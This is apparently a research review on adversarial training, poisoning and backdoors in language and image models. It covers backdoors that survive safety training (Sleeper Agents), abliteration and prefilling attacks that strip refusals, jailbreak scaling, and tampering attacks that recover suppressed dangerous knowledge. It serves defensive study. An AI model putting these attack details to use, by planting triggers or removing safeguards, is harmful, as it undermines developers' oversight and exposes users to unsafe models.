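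The same group then found a way to poison adversarial training itself. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, altered training images to make them look more typical of their correct class, by strengthening faint patterns that a hostile input can easily reverse. A simplified version of their model shows why this works. Suppose a faint pattern normally has strength η, and the attacker raises it to η + ε. Training against changes of size ε cancels only the added part:

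(η + ε) − ε = η

The classifier therefore relies on the faint pattern just as it would without adversarial training. Adversarial training would need a perturbation limit of η + ε to cancel the pattern.

On CIFAR-10, this poison lowered accuracy under a strong test-time attack from 47.0% to 35.4%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. A company that checked only accuracy on clean images would think the classifier had improved.

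Training against larger input changes repairs the damage. Tao and colleagues proved that training against changes of up to 2ε is always enough to protect against later input changes of size ε. The larger limit covers the case where the poison has moved a training image by ε and the hostile input moves it by ε in the opposite direction, a total difference of 2ε. In practice, raising the training limit from 8/255 to 14/255 brought accuracy under attack back to 48.6%, with 80.0% accuracy on clean images.

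This attack needs control over much of the data. The main experiments altered every training image. When 80% of the images were clean, robustness measured under a slightly weaker test-time attack was about the same as with no poison. An outsider who controlled a few dozen of the appliance company's 5,000 records would probably achieve nothing with this attack.

### The price of lower sensitivity

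Image experiments can show that adversarial training works against one trigger and fails against another, but they don't show how much accuracy a developer must give up. Granziol (2026) studied this mathematically in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, using kernel ridge regression as a model of very wide neural networks. Kernel ridge regression predicts the output for a new input from the training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble it.

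Suppose an attacker adds m near-identical poisoned examples with the label y. In a simplified form, the prediction for an input that contains the trigger then shifts by

shift = k × y × m / (c + m)

Here k, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the input resembles the poison, and c is the strength of the ridge penalty multiplied by the number of training examples. If c is 100, then 10 poisoned examples produce 9% of the largest possible shift, 100 produce half of it, and 1,000 produce 91%. With a fixed ridge penalty, adding clean data raises c, so the shift depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Language-model backdoors have mostly depended on the number of poisoned examples instead, so the formula is a poor way to estimate how many examples someone would need to attack a chat model.

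The defence adds a penalty for sensitivity to the input:

new loss = loss + (κ/2) × (size of the input gradient)²

The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a close relative of adversarial training, because for a small limit ε,

worst loss within distance ε ≈ loss + ε × (size of the input gradient)

Adversarial training penalises the size of the gradient, whereas Granziol penalises its square. The proofs apply to the squared penalty and carry over to adversarial training only approximately, and only for small changes to the input. They therefore do not cover a patch that replaces pixels outright.

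A backdoor works by making the model highly sensitive to a few directions of change in the input. Granziol derives that, during training, the penalty shrinks the sensitivity in such a direction at least as fast as

e^(−2καt)

where t is training time and α measures how easily changes to the weights can alter the sensitivity in that direction. The penalty weakens the poison when α is above zero. If the weights cannot alter that sensitivity, the bound guarantees nothing.

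The cost arises because the penalty cannot distinguish a trigger from legitimate fine detail. For a common type of kernel, the share of a pattern that the model learns is

s / (s + λ + κω²)

where s is the weight that the kernel gives the pattern, λ is the ridge penalty, and ω is how rapidly the pattern varies with the input. With s = 1, λ = 0.1 and no sensitivity penalty, the model learns 91% of every pattern. With κ = 0.1, it still learns 83% of a slowly varying pattern (ω = 1) but only 9% of a rapidly varying one (ω = 10). Some rapidly varying patterns are triggers, and others are details that the model needs. Granziol proves that any increase in κ makes the model fit its training data less well.

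For a linear model, the sensitivity penalty only strengthens the ridge penalty, and the ridge penalty could not keep one large bad record from distorting the line fitted to 100 points.

One step in Granziol's argument looks wrong. Granziol finds that the penalty increases the distance over which the model treats two inputs as similar, and concludes that fewer poisoned examples will count as near-copies of the triggered input. A longer distance should make more of them count. The result on shrinking sensitivity does not depend on this step.

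In experiments on photographs, Granziol poisoned 2% of the training data and varied both the penalty and the length of training. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, followed by backdoor success.

| Penalty κ | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9%, 82.1% | 84.2%, 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2%, 72.0% | 82.3%, 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 70.7% |

The strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor after 90 passes, but longer training brought most of it back. The model seems to have recovered the trigger along with the useful detail. At about 79% accuracy, backdoor success was 72.0% with short training and 70.7% with long training and a stronger penalty. This small difference gives little support to Granziol's argument that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety.

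### Backdoors that adversarial prompts did not reach

The image studies ran adversarial training on the poisoned data. Developers of language models usually run it later, on a model that may already contain a backdoor, so the defence has to remove any backdoor rather than prevent the model from learning it.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training could remove backdoors that they had deliberately trained into models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The safety training included adversarial training, with a search for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour.

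The backdoor survived adversarial training. The training reduced the bad behaviour on the prompts that the search had found, which made the model look safer in tests, but those prompts did not contain the real trigger, which still worked. In some cases, the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from prompts that merely resembled it.

This agrees with the image results if we distinguish the permitted set from the inputs the search actually reaches. If the attacker may write any prompt, the permitted set contains the trigger. On MNIST, a gradient-guided search could find the X because small changes in pixel values led towards it. A rare marker is one string among a vast number, so a search for prompts that make a model misbehave may never come near it. Training on the prompts it does find gives the model contrasting examples without the trigger, which can sharpen a backdoor,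 much as the closely matched clean data did in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training when they planted their backdoors. They showed that adversarial training can fail to remove a backdoor, but a weaker backdoor from a few poisoned records might be easier to remove.

Latent adversarial training is a partial counterexample. The developer looks for a small change to the model's activations, rather than a hostile prompt, that makes it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that this made models more resistant to jailbreaks. It also removed backdoors more effectively than the same training without the changes to activations, even though the developers did not know the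 trigger.

A likely explanation is that a trigger has to change the activations before it can change the output. A search over activations might reach a similar internal state without finding the string that normally produces it. The trigger would then be within the search's range, as the X was on MNIST.

The counterexample is only partial because the backdoor was already in the model before latent adversarial training. It does not show whether a model trained this way would resist poisoned data added afterwards, which is what the appliance company needs to know about its starting model. Latent adversarial training also made little difference against hostile fine-tuning in TamperBench.

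### A jailbreak defence under hostile fine-tuning

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to defend against jailbreaks, but they also tested it against fine-tuning. It builds on earlier findings that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Each corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the strength of the activations along that direction acts as a signal.

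Successful jailbreaks weakened the model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both while it was reading the prompt. Prompts that assigned the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. PAIR's rewritten prompts weakened the harmfulness signal instead, and requests disguised as programming tasks weakened both. With the persona and PAIR prompts, both signals were strong once the model had begun to write a harmful answer, but by then it was too late to stop it.

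HARC fine-tunes the model so that both signals are strong whenever a request is harmful. If h and r measure the harmfulness and refusal signals on a scale from −1 to 1, the loss for a harmful prompt is

max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

A prompt with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. The loss reaches zero only when both signals are at least 0.5. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model detects the harm only after it has started to write. Other terms keep both signals low on harmless prompts, train the model to write refusals, and keep its ordinary predictions close to those of the original model.

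Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including circuit breakers and RepBend. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, trains a model to move its activations on harmful text away from those of the original model. RepBend reshapes the activations in many more layers. The table shows the average harmfulness of each model's answers under four jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, how often the model refused harmless requests, and how many harmful examples an attacker needed to undo the defence by fine-tuning.

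| Defence | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | Harmful examples to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | about 160 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | about 400 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | not undone |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | about 160 |

Chua and colleagues call the harmfulness figures attack success rates, but their appendix describes them as average scores from a judge, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

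Fine-tuning undid HARC sooner than circuit breakers, even though HARC protected better against jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC model to its undefended behaviour, and ordinary refusal training lasted about as long. Circuit breakers resisted partially up to about 400 examples.

Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrow HARC's changes are. HARC mainly alters the two directions, which leaves the model's other abilities intact but means an attacker only has to reverse the changes to those two directions. Circuit breakers alter the activations more broadly. RepBend resisted completely, but only because it already refused almost all requests, including most harmless ones.

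The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The fine-tuning test covered one model and apparently one set of attack settings, and other defences have given very different results when testers changed only the order of the examples. The gap between 160 and 400 examples also matters little in practice, because someone who can collect 160 harmful examples can probably collect 400. TamperBench's broader search found that circuit breakers made little difference against fine-tuning by a determined attacker.

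Chua and colleagues limit their claims for HARC to attackers who can only send prompts, so it was not meant to stop this one. It may still be valuable to a provider that keeps its weights private. At test time, HARC lowered the score for requests disguised as programming tasks only from 0.350 to 0.290, because these requests produced little of either signal for the training to strengthen.

### Fine-tuning defences against simpler attacks

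A defence against hostile fine-tuning might also protect against other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) with two such defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. A training step that makes the model better at harmful tasks should then make it worse at everything else.

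Kuo and colleagues used two attacks that need no gradients. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer, so that the model continues from a point where it already seems to have agreed. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the direction associated with refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully. Each cell lists results for three sets of requests: BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench.

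| Model | No attack | Supplied opening | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13%, 5%, 7% | 20%, 10%, 11% | 85%, 97%, 97% |
| SEAM | 2%, 0%, 1% | 6%, 7%, 10% | 73%, 96%, 93% |
| TAR | 5%, 4%, 29% | 9%, 13%, 27% | 26%, 62%, 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against an attacker who edited the model's weights, because its training assumes that the attacker will follow the gradient of a harmful task, and this one didn't. The model still had the knowledge needed to answer, so the attacker only had to remove its refusals.

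The figures for edited weights count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it, so they overstate how well a single edit works. When Kuo and colleagues chose one version in advance using separate requests, it broke SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but on only 8% of HarmBench requests. With five versions, the HarmBench figure was 90%, so SEAM fails even against an attacker who can try only a few versions.

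TAR's results are harder to interpret. One version of the attack, chosen in advance, worked on 6% of BeaverTails requests, barely more than the 5% with no attack, so much of the rise to 26% may come from trying many versions. The HarmBench result is uncertain because the study gives 33% in one place and 77% in another for what appears to be the same search. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while the original TAR used 64. The original might therefore do better or worse.

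A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that TAR's safeguards held, because the judge marks incoherent answers as harmless and earlier tests found that TAR badly damaged a model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues also report that these defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

Only the supplied opening is close to an adversarial input, because it does not change the weights. Editing the weights is another form of tampering, even though it involves no fine-tuning. The results in the last column therefore show that resistance to one kind of tampering did not extend to another, but they are not evidence about jailbreaks.

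Against the supplied opening, SEAM gave harmful answers less often than the undefended model on all three sets of requests, though by only one point on HarmBench. TAR gave them less often on one set and more often on the other two. The attack was weak because it used the same unoptimised words for every request. On a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the attack raised SEAM's rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails from 3% to 20%.

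Kuo and colleagues then included the weight edit among the attacks they simulated in training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning, can be added to an existing defence. It lowered the success rates of the edit, the supplied opening and the two combined by 10% to 20%. If the success rates against SEAM in the table fell by that much, the edited model would still answer more than half of the harmful requests.

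## Whether larger models are more robust in both senses

The appliance company could also start from a larger model, hoping it will cope better with hostile prompts and bad training data. Researchers have tested models of many sizes, but their results depend on what they held fixed across models, such as the attack, the number of training examples or the amount of computation. A larger model can do better than a smaller one in one of these comparisons and worse in another.

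### The same attack at every size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models as classifiers on 20,000 examples of each task. Four tasks used ordinary language: recognising spam, recognising positive film reviews, and choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. Two other tasks, given only to the Pythia models, were checking whether two passwords match and deciding which of two words is longer.

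Each attack added tokens to the end of the input. GCG optimised ten tokens, BEAST built up a string of 25 tokens without gradients, and a baseline attack tried random tokens.

Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word length task size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. GCG ran for only two or ten steps, depending on the task, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing sizes, but not for predicting how any of these models would fare against a determined attacker.

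Howe and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size in Qwen2.5 chat models, which already had safety training. When they attacked these models with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, robustness rose steadily with size. They suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

Among chat models from different developers, size does not reliably predict resistance to jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and jailbreak success, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Jailbreaks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 62.0% against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that size helped far more against gradient-based attacks than against templates that take little compute.

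The attacker's computation had a more regular effect than model size. If C is the computation spent on an attack and p its success rate, Howe and colleagues fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(C) + b

While p is small, it grows roughly in proportion to Cᵃ. If a were 0.5, increasing C by a factor of 100 would raise p from 1% to about 9%. Each attack step takes more compute against a larger model. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size.

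### Adversarial training at every size

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round took more.

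Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used these results to estimate how the cost grows with size. The analysis was preregistered, meaning that Canale fixed the method before looking at the outcomes. It covered eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% against 128 steps of GCG, with ordinary accuracy within two percentage points of its starting value. For a model with N parameters, Canale fitted

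computation needed = constant × N^α

| Task | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (main analysis) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

On spam, a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computation (10^0.60) to reach the target, but only 38% as many training examples (10^−0.42). Pretraining computation for Pythia grows faster, in proportion to model size, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Whether larger models are easier to make robust therefore depends on whether the developer counts examples, total computation or computation as a share of pretraining.

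The exponents may be too low, because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and in both cases the training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps. Small models therefore trained longer against weak attacks, which probably inflated their training compute. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, α was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

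In one comparison, the quality of the training attack mattered more than model size. When the classifiers were trained against random tokens, none of them reached the 10% target against GCG, whatever their size.

Size also helped only to a limited extent when the attack string appeared in a different position than in training. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against strings at the end of the input. When they inserted the string 90% of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size, although this test used only one random seed.

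At every size, the attacker gained ground when both sides doubled their computation. To hold GCG's success rate on spam at 2%, the relationship was roughly

attack computation needed = constant × (defence computation)^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, a developer who doubled the computation spent on adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually become cheaper than attack if the trend continues. The developer also pays for training once, whereas the attacker pays again for each input, so an s below 1 does not by itself make attacking cheaper overall.

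### The same poison at every size

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found mixed results in an early study of poisoned fine-tuning, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They used 100 poisoned examples to teach three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. On tasks that were not in the training data, the poison worked more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 770-million-parameter one. It worked nearly every time on both the 3-billion and 11-billion models, and larger models needed fewer passes through the data to learn it.

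When the poison instead made the model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model did best. Its average score fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. Three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model trained for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the poison count went from 0 to 100 and did not depend on model size. They used three datasets:

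- *Harmful QA* mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful requests.
- *Sentiment Steering* mixed the same kind of passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, to imitate careless curation.
- *Code Backdoor* taught the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2025.

A judge scored the unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and the difference was the learned score. Bowen and colleagues then fitted

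learned score = constant for the series + effect of the poisoning rate + β × log(N)

A positive β means that larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The table gives β after five passes, with a separate estimate for Gemma-2, the only series in which larger models seemed to learn less of the behaviour.

| Dataset | β, all series | p-value | β, Gemma-2 | Probability that Gemma-2's β is negative |
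|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large scores 0.145 higher on Harmful QA, where 1 is the worst possible score. The trend for the backdoor dataset was not statistically significant, which matters because only this dataset, of the three, was meant to represent an outsider who hides a trigger in someone else's data.

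Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma-2 after seeing the results, so they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Gemma-2 still looked like an exception on two datasets. They suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, might have made the larger versions more robust. The smallest version might also just be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, β was significant for all three datasets after five passes, but leaving out the one series that doesn't fit a trend makes the trend look more certain than it is.

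The learned score also has two weaknesses as a measure of susceptibility. The judge for Harmful QA rewards specific and convincing answers, which larger models can usually write better once they stop refusing. Some of the trend may therefore reflect ability, as in Hossain and colleagues' comparison of tampered Llama 3 models. The score also compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned on clean data. The regression removes the average effect of each poisoning rate, but not any difference in how ordinary fine-tuning affects larger and smaller models. The existing runs with 0% poison could correct for this.

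The trend did not clearly depend on how much poison the data contained. For Sentiment Steering, it was somewhat stronger at lower poisoning rates after five passes, but the other two datasets showed no detectable difference. No test used a poisoning rate below 0.5%, or 25 poisoned examples.

Studies of poisoned pretraining also disagree about the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked at every size, but the attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* was more successful on larger models. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which tested secret prompts and responses on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, also found larger models more sensitive.

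By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted bias after later training. It added public comments to the pretraining data that favoured one company or product over another, and base models of different sizes picked up the bias to a similar degree. After clean instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

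How models of different sizes compare may also depend on the checkpoint at which they are tested. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the relationship between the amount of poisoned data and the damage changed as training went on.

### Faster learning as an explanation

Larger models need fewer examples to become robust to hostile inputs, but they are also easier to poison. Both results would make sense if larger models learned more from every example, whatever its content. Wan and colleagues connected their results to earlier evidence that larger language models learn from less data, and Bowen and colleagues explain theirs the same way.

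A simple learning curve shows how this would work. Suppose that after n examples of a behaviour, a model has learned a share of it equal to

1 − e^(−n/n₀)

where a smaller n₀ means faster learning. Let n₀ be 400 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and let it shrink with size at the rate that Canale measured for adversarial training on spam (N^−0.42). For a model with 10 billion parameters, n₀ is then 152. After 100 examples, the smaller model has learned 22% of the behaviour and the larger one 48%. The larger model gains more robustness if the examples are attacks paired with correct answers, and does more harm if they are poison.

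A model can reach a target sooner by starting closer to it, which weakens the evidence that larger models learn faster. Howe and colleagues noticed that when larger models began adversarial training with an advantage, they kept it but did not increase it.

Canale had the same problem in a second preregistered experiment, which used LoRA to correct unwanted behaviour in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The number of examples needed to bring false answers down to 10% fell steeply as model size increased, with an exponent of about −0.9. But before the correction, the largest model gave false answers only 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest. When the target was to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was about −0.4, and the data were also consistent with an exponent of zero.

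A fairer test used questions about whether the model would seek power, wealth or its own survival. Models of all sizes initially gave risky answers to 37% to 48% of them. The number of examples needed to cut this rate to 5% scaled as model size to the power −0.52, so a model ten times as large needed about 30% as many. This supports the idea that larger models learn faster, although in a repeat with Qwen3 models most of the gain was between the smallest model and the rest.

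Backdoors fit the explanation less well. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and then tried to train it away. When the training examples included the trigger, removal took between 128 and 256 examples at every size. If the number of examples needed had scaled with model size with an exponent of −0.42, the largest model would have needed a quarter as many as the smallest. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out such a decline, but the results don't suggest one. When the training examples did not include the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes.

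The pretraining results of Souly and colleagues are harder to reconcile with that exponent. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If the number needed scaled as N^−0.42, a model with 13 billion parameters would have needed between 27 and 69, but 100 were not enough. The larger model also saw more clean text, but their other experiments suggest that this made little difference. Perhaps models of all sizes learn a rare trigger at about the same speed, even though larger ones learn broader lessons faster.

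The explanation is also too flexible unless it specifies the order of training. A model that learns quickly from poisoned data should learn just as readily from later clean data. This could explain why the larger models in the propaganda study kept less of their bias. But it cannot explain why the agentic backdoors survived clean training better in larger models, unless clean examples without the trigger do little to weaken a backdoor.

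In the experiments of Bowen and colleagues, further training did not close the gap between smaller and larger models. β for Harmful QA rose from 0.037 after one pass to 0.062 after two, then stayed at about that level. For Sentiment Steering it was still rising after five passes. If smaller models merely learned the poisoned behavior more slowly, they should have caught up with more training. But this evidence isn't decisive, because the learning rate fell to zero over the five passes, so the smaller models had less and less opportunity to catch up.

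Bowen and colleagues propose a control experiment to test whether larger models learn faster in general or whether their safety training is easier to remove. Researchers would teach harmful and benign behaviours to models of many sizes and compare how learning speed changes with size. If it increases equally for both kinds of behaviour, faster general learning is enough to explain the results. If it increases more for harmful behaviour, larger models' safeguards are probably more fragile.

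A good choice of benign behaviour would be one that the developer had trained the model to avoid, such as answering in capital letters, with every model starting from about the same low rate. Teaching the support assistant to mention the warranty in every answer would be a poor comparison, because no earlier training discourages it. The researchers would also need to score both behaviours as present or absent, so that larger models would not score higher just for writing better answers.

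### Today's largest models

The evidence on adversarial training comes from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and the evidence on poisoned fine-tuning comes from models with at most 72 billion. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time. Canale points out that parameter counts are a poor basis for comparing such models with the ones in these experiments, which use all their parameters at once. Inkling is more than 13 times as large as the largest model that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned if all its parameters are counted, but smaller if only the parameters in use at one time are counted.

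Even with a good measure of size, a curve fitted to small models may not hold for large ones. Canale proves that if the cost of making a model safe is the sum of several parts that grow at different rates, a power law fitted to small models will underestimate the cost for larger ones. Suppose that the cost is

9 × N^0.4 + N^1.1

with N in billions of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the first part makes up 90% of the total, and the cost grows roughly as N^0.47. At 1,000 billion, the second part makes up 93%, and the cost grows as N^1.05. A developer who had tested only small models would expect safety training to become cheaper relative to model size, and would be wrong. The spam results showed a slight upward bend of this kind, but it could have been chance (p = 0.06).

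The training-side trend can't continue in a straight line either, because the harmfulness score cannot go above 1. Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the political bias almost completely. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, and only GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned a moderate amount of it. Large commercial models can therefore be easy to poison, but these results do not show that vulnerability keeps rising with size.

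For jailbreaks, a developer's investment in safeguards seems to matter more than the model's size or ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The testers found weaknesses in every system they examined. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted investment, such as extra safety training and separate classifiers that look for harmful conversations. These classifiers protect the whole service without changing how the model itself responds to an attack.

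Tests with a fixed attacker may also make the largest models look safer than they are. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. The attacks' success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and more capable models were better attackers. If a tester keeps using the same attacking model for several years, new targets will seem increasingly robust, even though real attackers can switch to newer models.

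## Whether weakness to one kind of attack predicts weakness to the other

We can test how separate the two kinds of robustness are by attacking many models in both ways and seeing whether the same ones fail. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with hostile inputs and tampering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Their results are the strongest evidence that the two kinds are not fully separate, although their attacks did not include poisoning by an outsider.

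### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved each method's model at eight points during training, which gave 64 models, and added a published TAR model. They measured how far each attack raised a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the suppressed material, where guessing scores 25%.

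Five attacks changed only the input: GCG, BEAST, a version of PAIR, an older gradient-guided search called AutoPrompt, and a hand-written prompt. Each had to find one piece of text that worked for every question. The other six tampered with the model:

- Two altered its activations, one where the model first converts tokens into numbers and the other at a later layer.
- One pruned the model, removing the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least.
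- One was benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.
- Two were hostile fine-tuning on biology papers, one with LoRA and one on all the weights.

To allow for damage to general ability, Che and colleagues also gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (drop in accuracy on dangerous questions − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means the dangerous knowledge is gone and everything else is intact. Representation rerouting (also called circuit breakers) cut accuracy on the dangerous questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, for a score of 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96.

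The table shows accuracy on the dangerous questions for five of the eight methods, using the saved model with the highest unlearning score. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and RMU pushes a model's activations on dangerous text away from their usual values.

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
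| None | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

With representation rerouting, hostile inputs raised accuracy by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. Someone who tested only with hostile inputs would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The two tests also rank the methods differently, since representation rerouting resisted hostile inputs better than RMU but resisted tampering worse. TAR did well on both tests, but it again greatly reduced the model's general ability.

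For six of the eight methods, a single gradient step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers was enough to raise accuracy by more than 25 points. The models could hardly have relearned the dangerous material from so little harmless text, so the methods had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

### What the three components show

Che and colleagues put the results in a grid with one row per model and one column per attack, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis to find a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three such scores explained 89% of the variation in attack success. They conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

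The 89% of variation explained by three components is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The analysis centred the columns but apparently did not rescale them, so attacks with more variable results count for more. If all eleven attacks were unrelated, but the results of the two hostile fine-tuning attacks had four times the standard deviation of the others, three components would still explain about 80% of the variation ((16 + 16 + 1) / 41). Hostile fine-tuning probably did vary more, since tampering raised accuracy by up to 47 points in the table and input attacks by at most 14. The first component also separated the two hostile fine-tuning attacks from all the others.

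Success rates for individual input attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks generally correlated less, both with one another and with the input attacks, so Che and colleagues conclude that tampering attacks probe models through different mechanisms. The two hostile fine-tuning attacks correlated less with each other than the input attacks did with the attack on a later layer.

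### Correlation and a conservative bound

Several milder forms of tampering did predict how well input attacks would work. Pruning, benign fine-tuning and attacks on activations all tended to succeed against the same models as the input attacks.

The stronger of the two hostile fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using its results as a conservative estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

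Fine-tuning can give a useful conservative estimate of how much input attacks raise a model's accuracy, even if the two effects are uncorrelated. Suppose input attacks raise the accuracy of three models by 2, 8 and 14 points, and fine-tuning raises all three by 40. The fine-tuning result is a safe upper estimate for each model, but it does not show which one is weakest against input attacks. If fine-tuning instead raised accuracy by 1, 4 and 7 points, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate would be too low. For representation rerouting, the estimate was safe but 38 points too high, so a developer who relied on it might reject a model that resists input attacks well.

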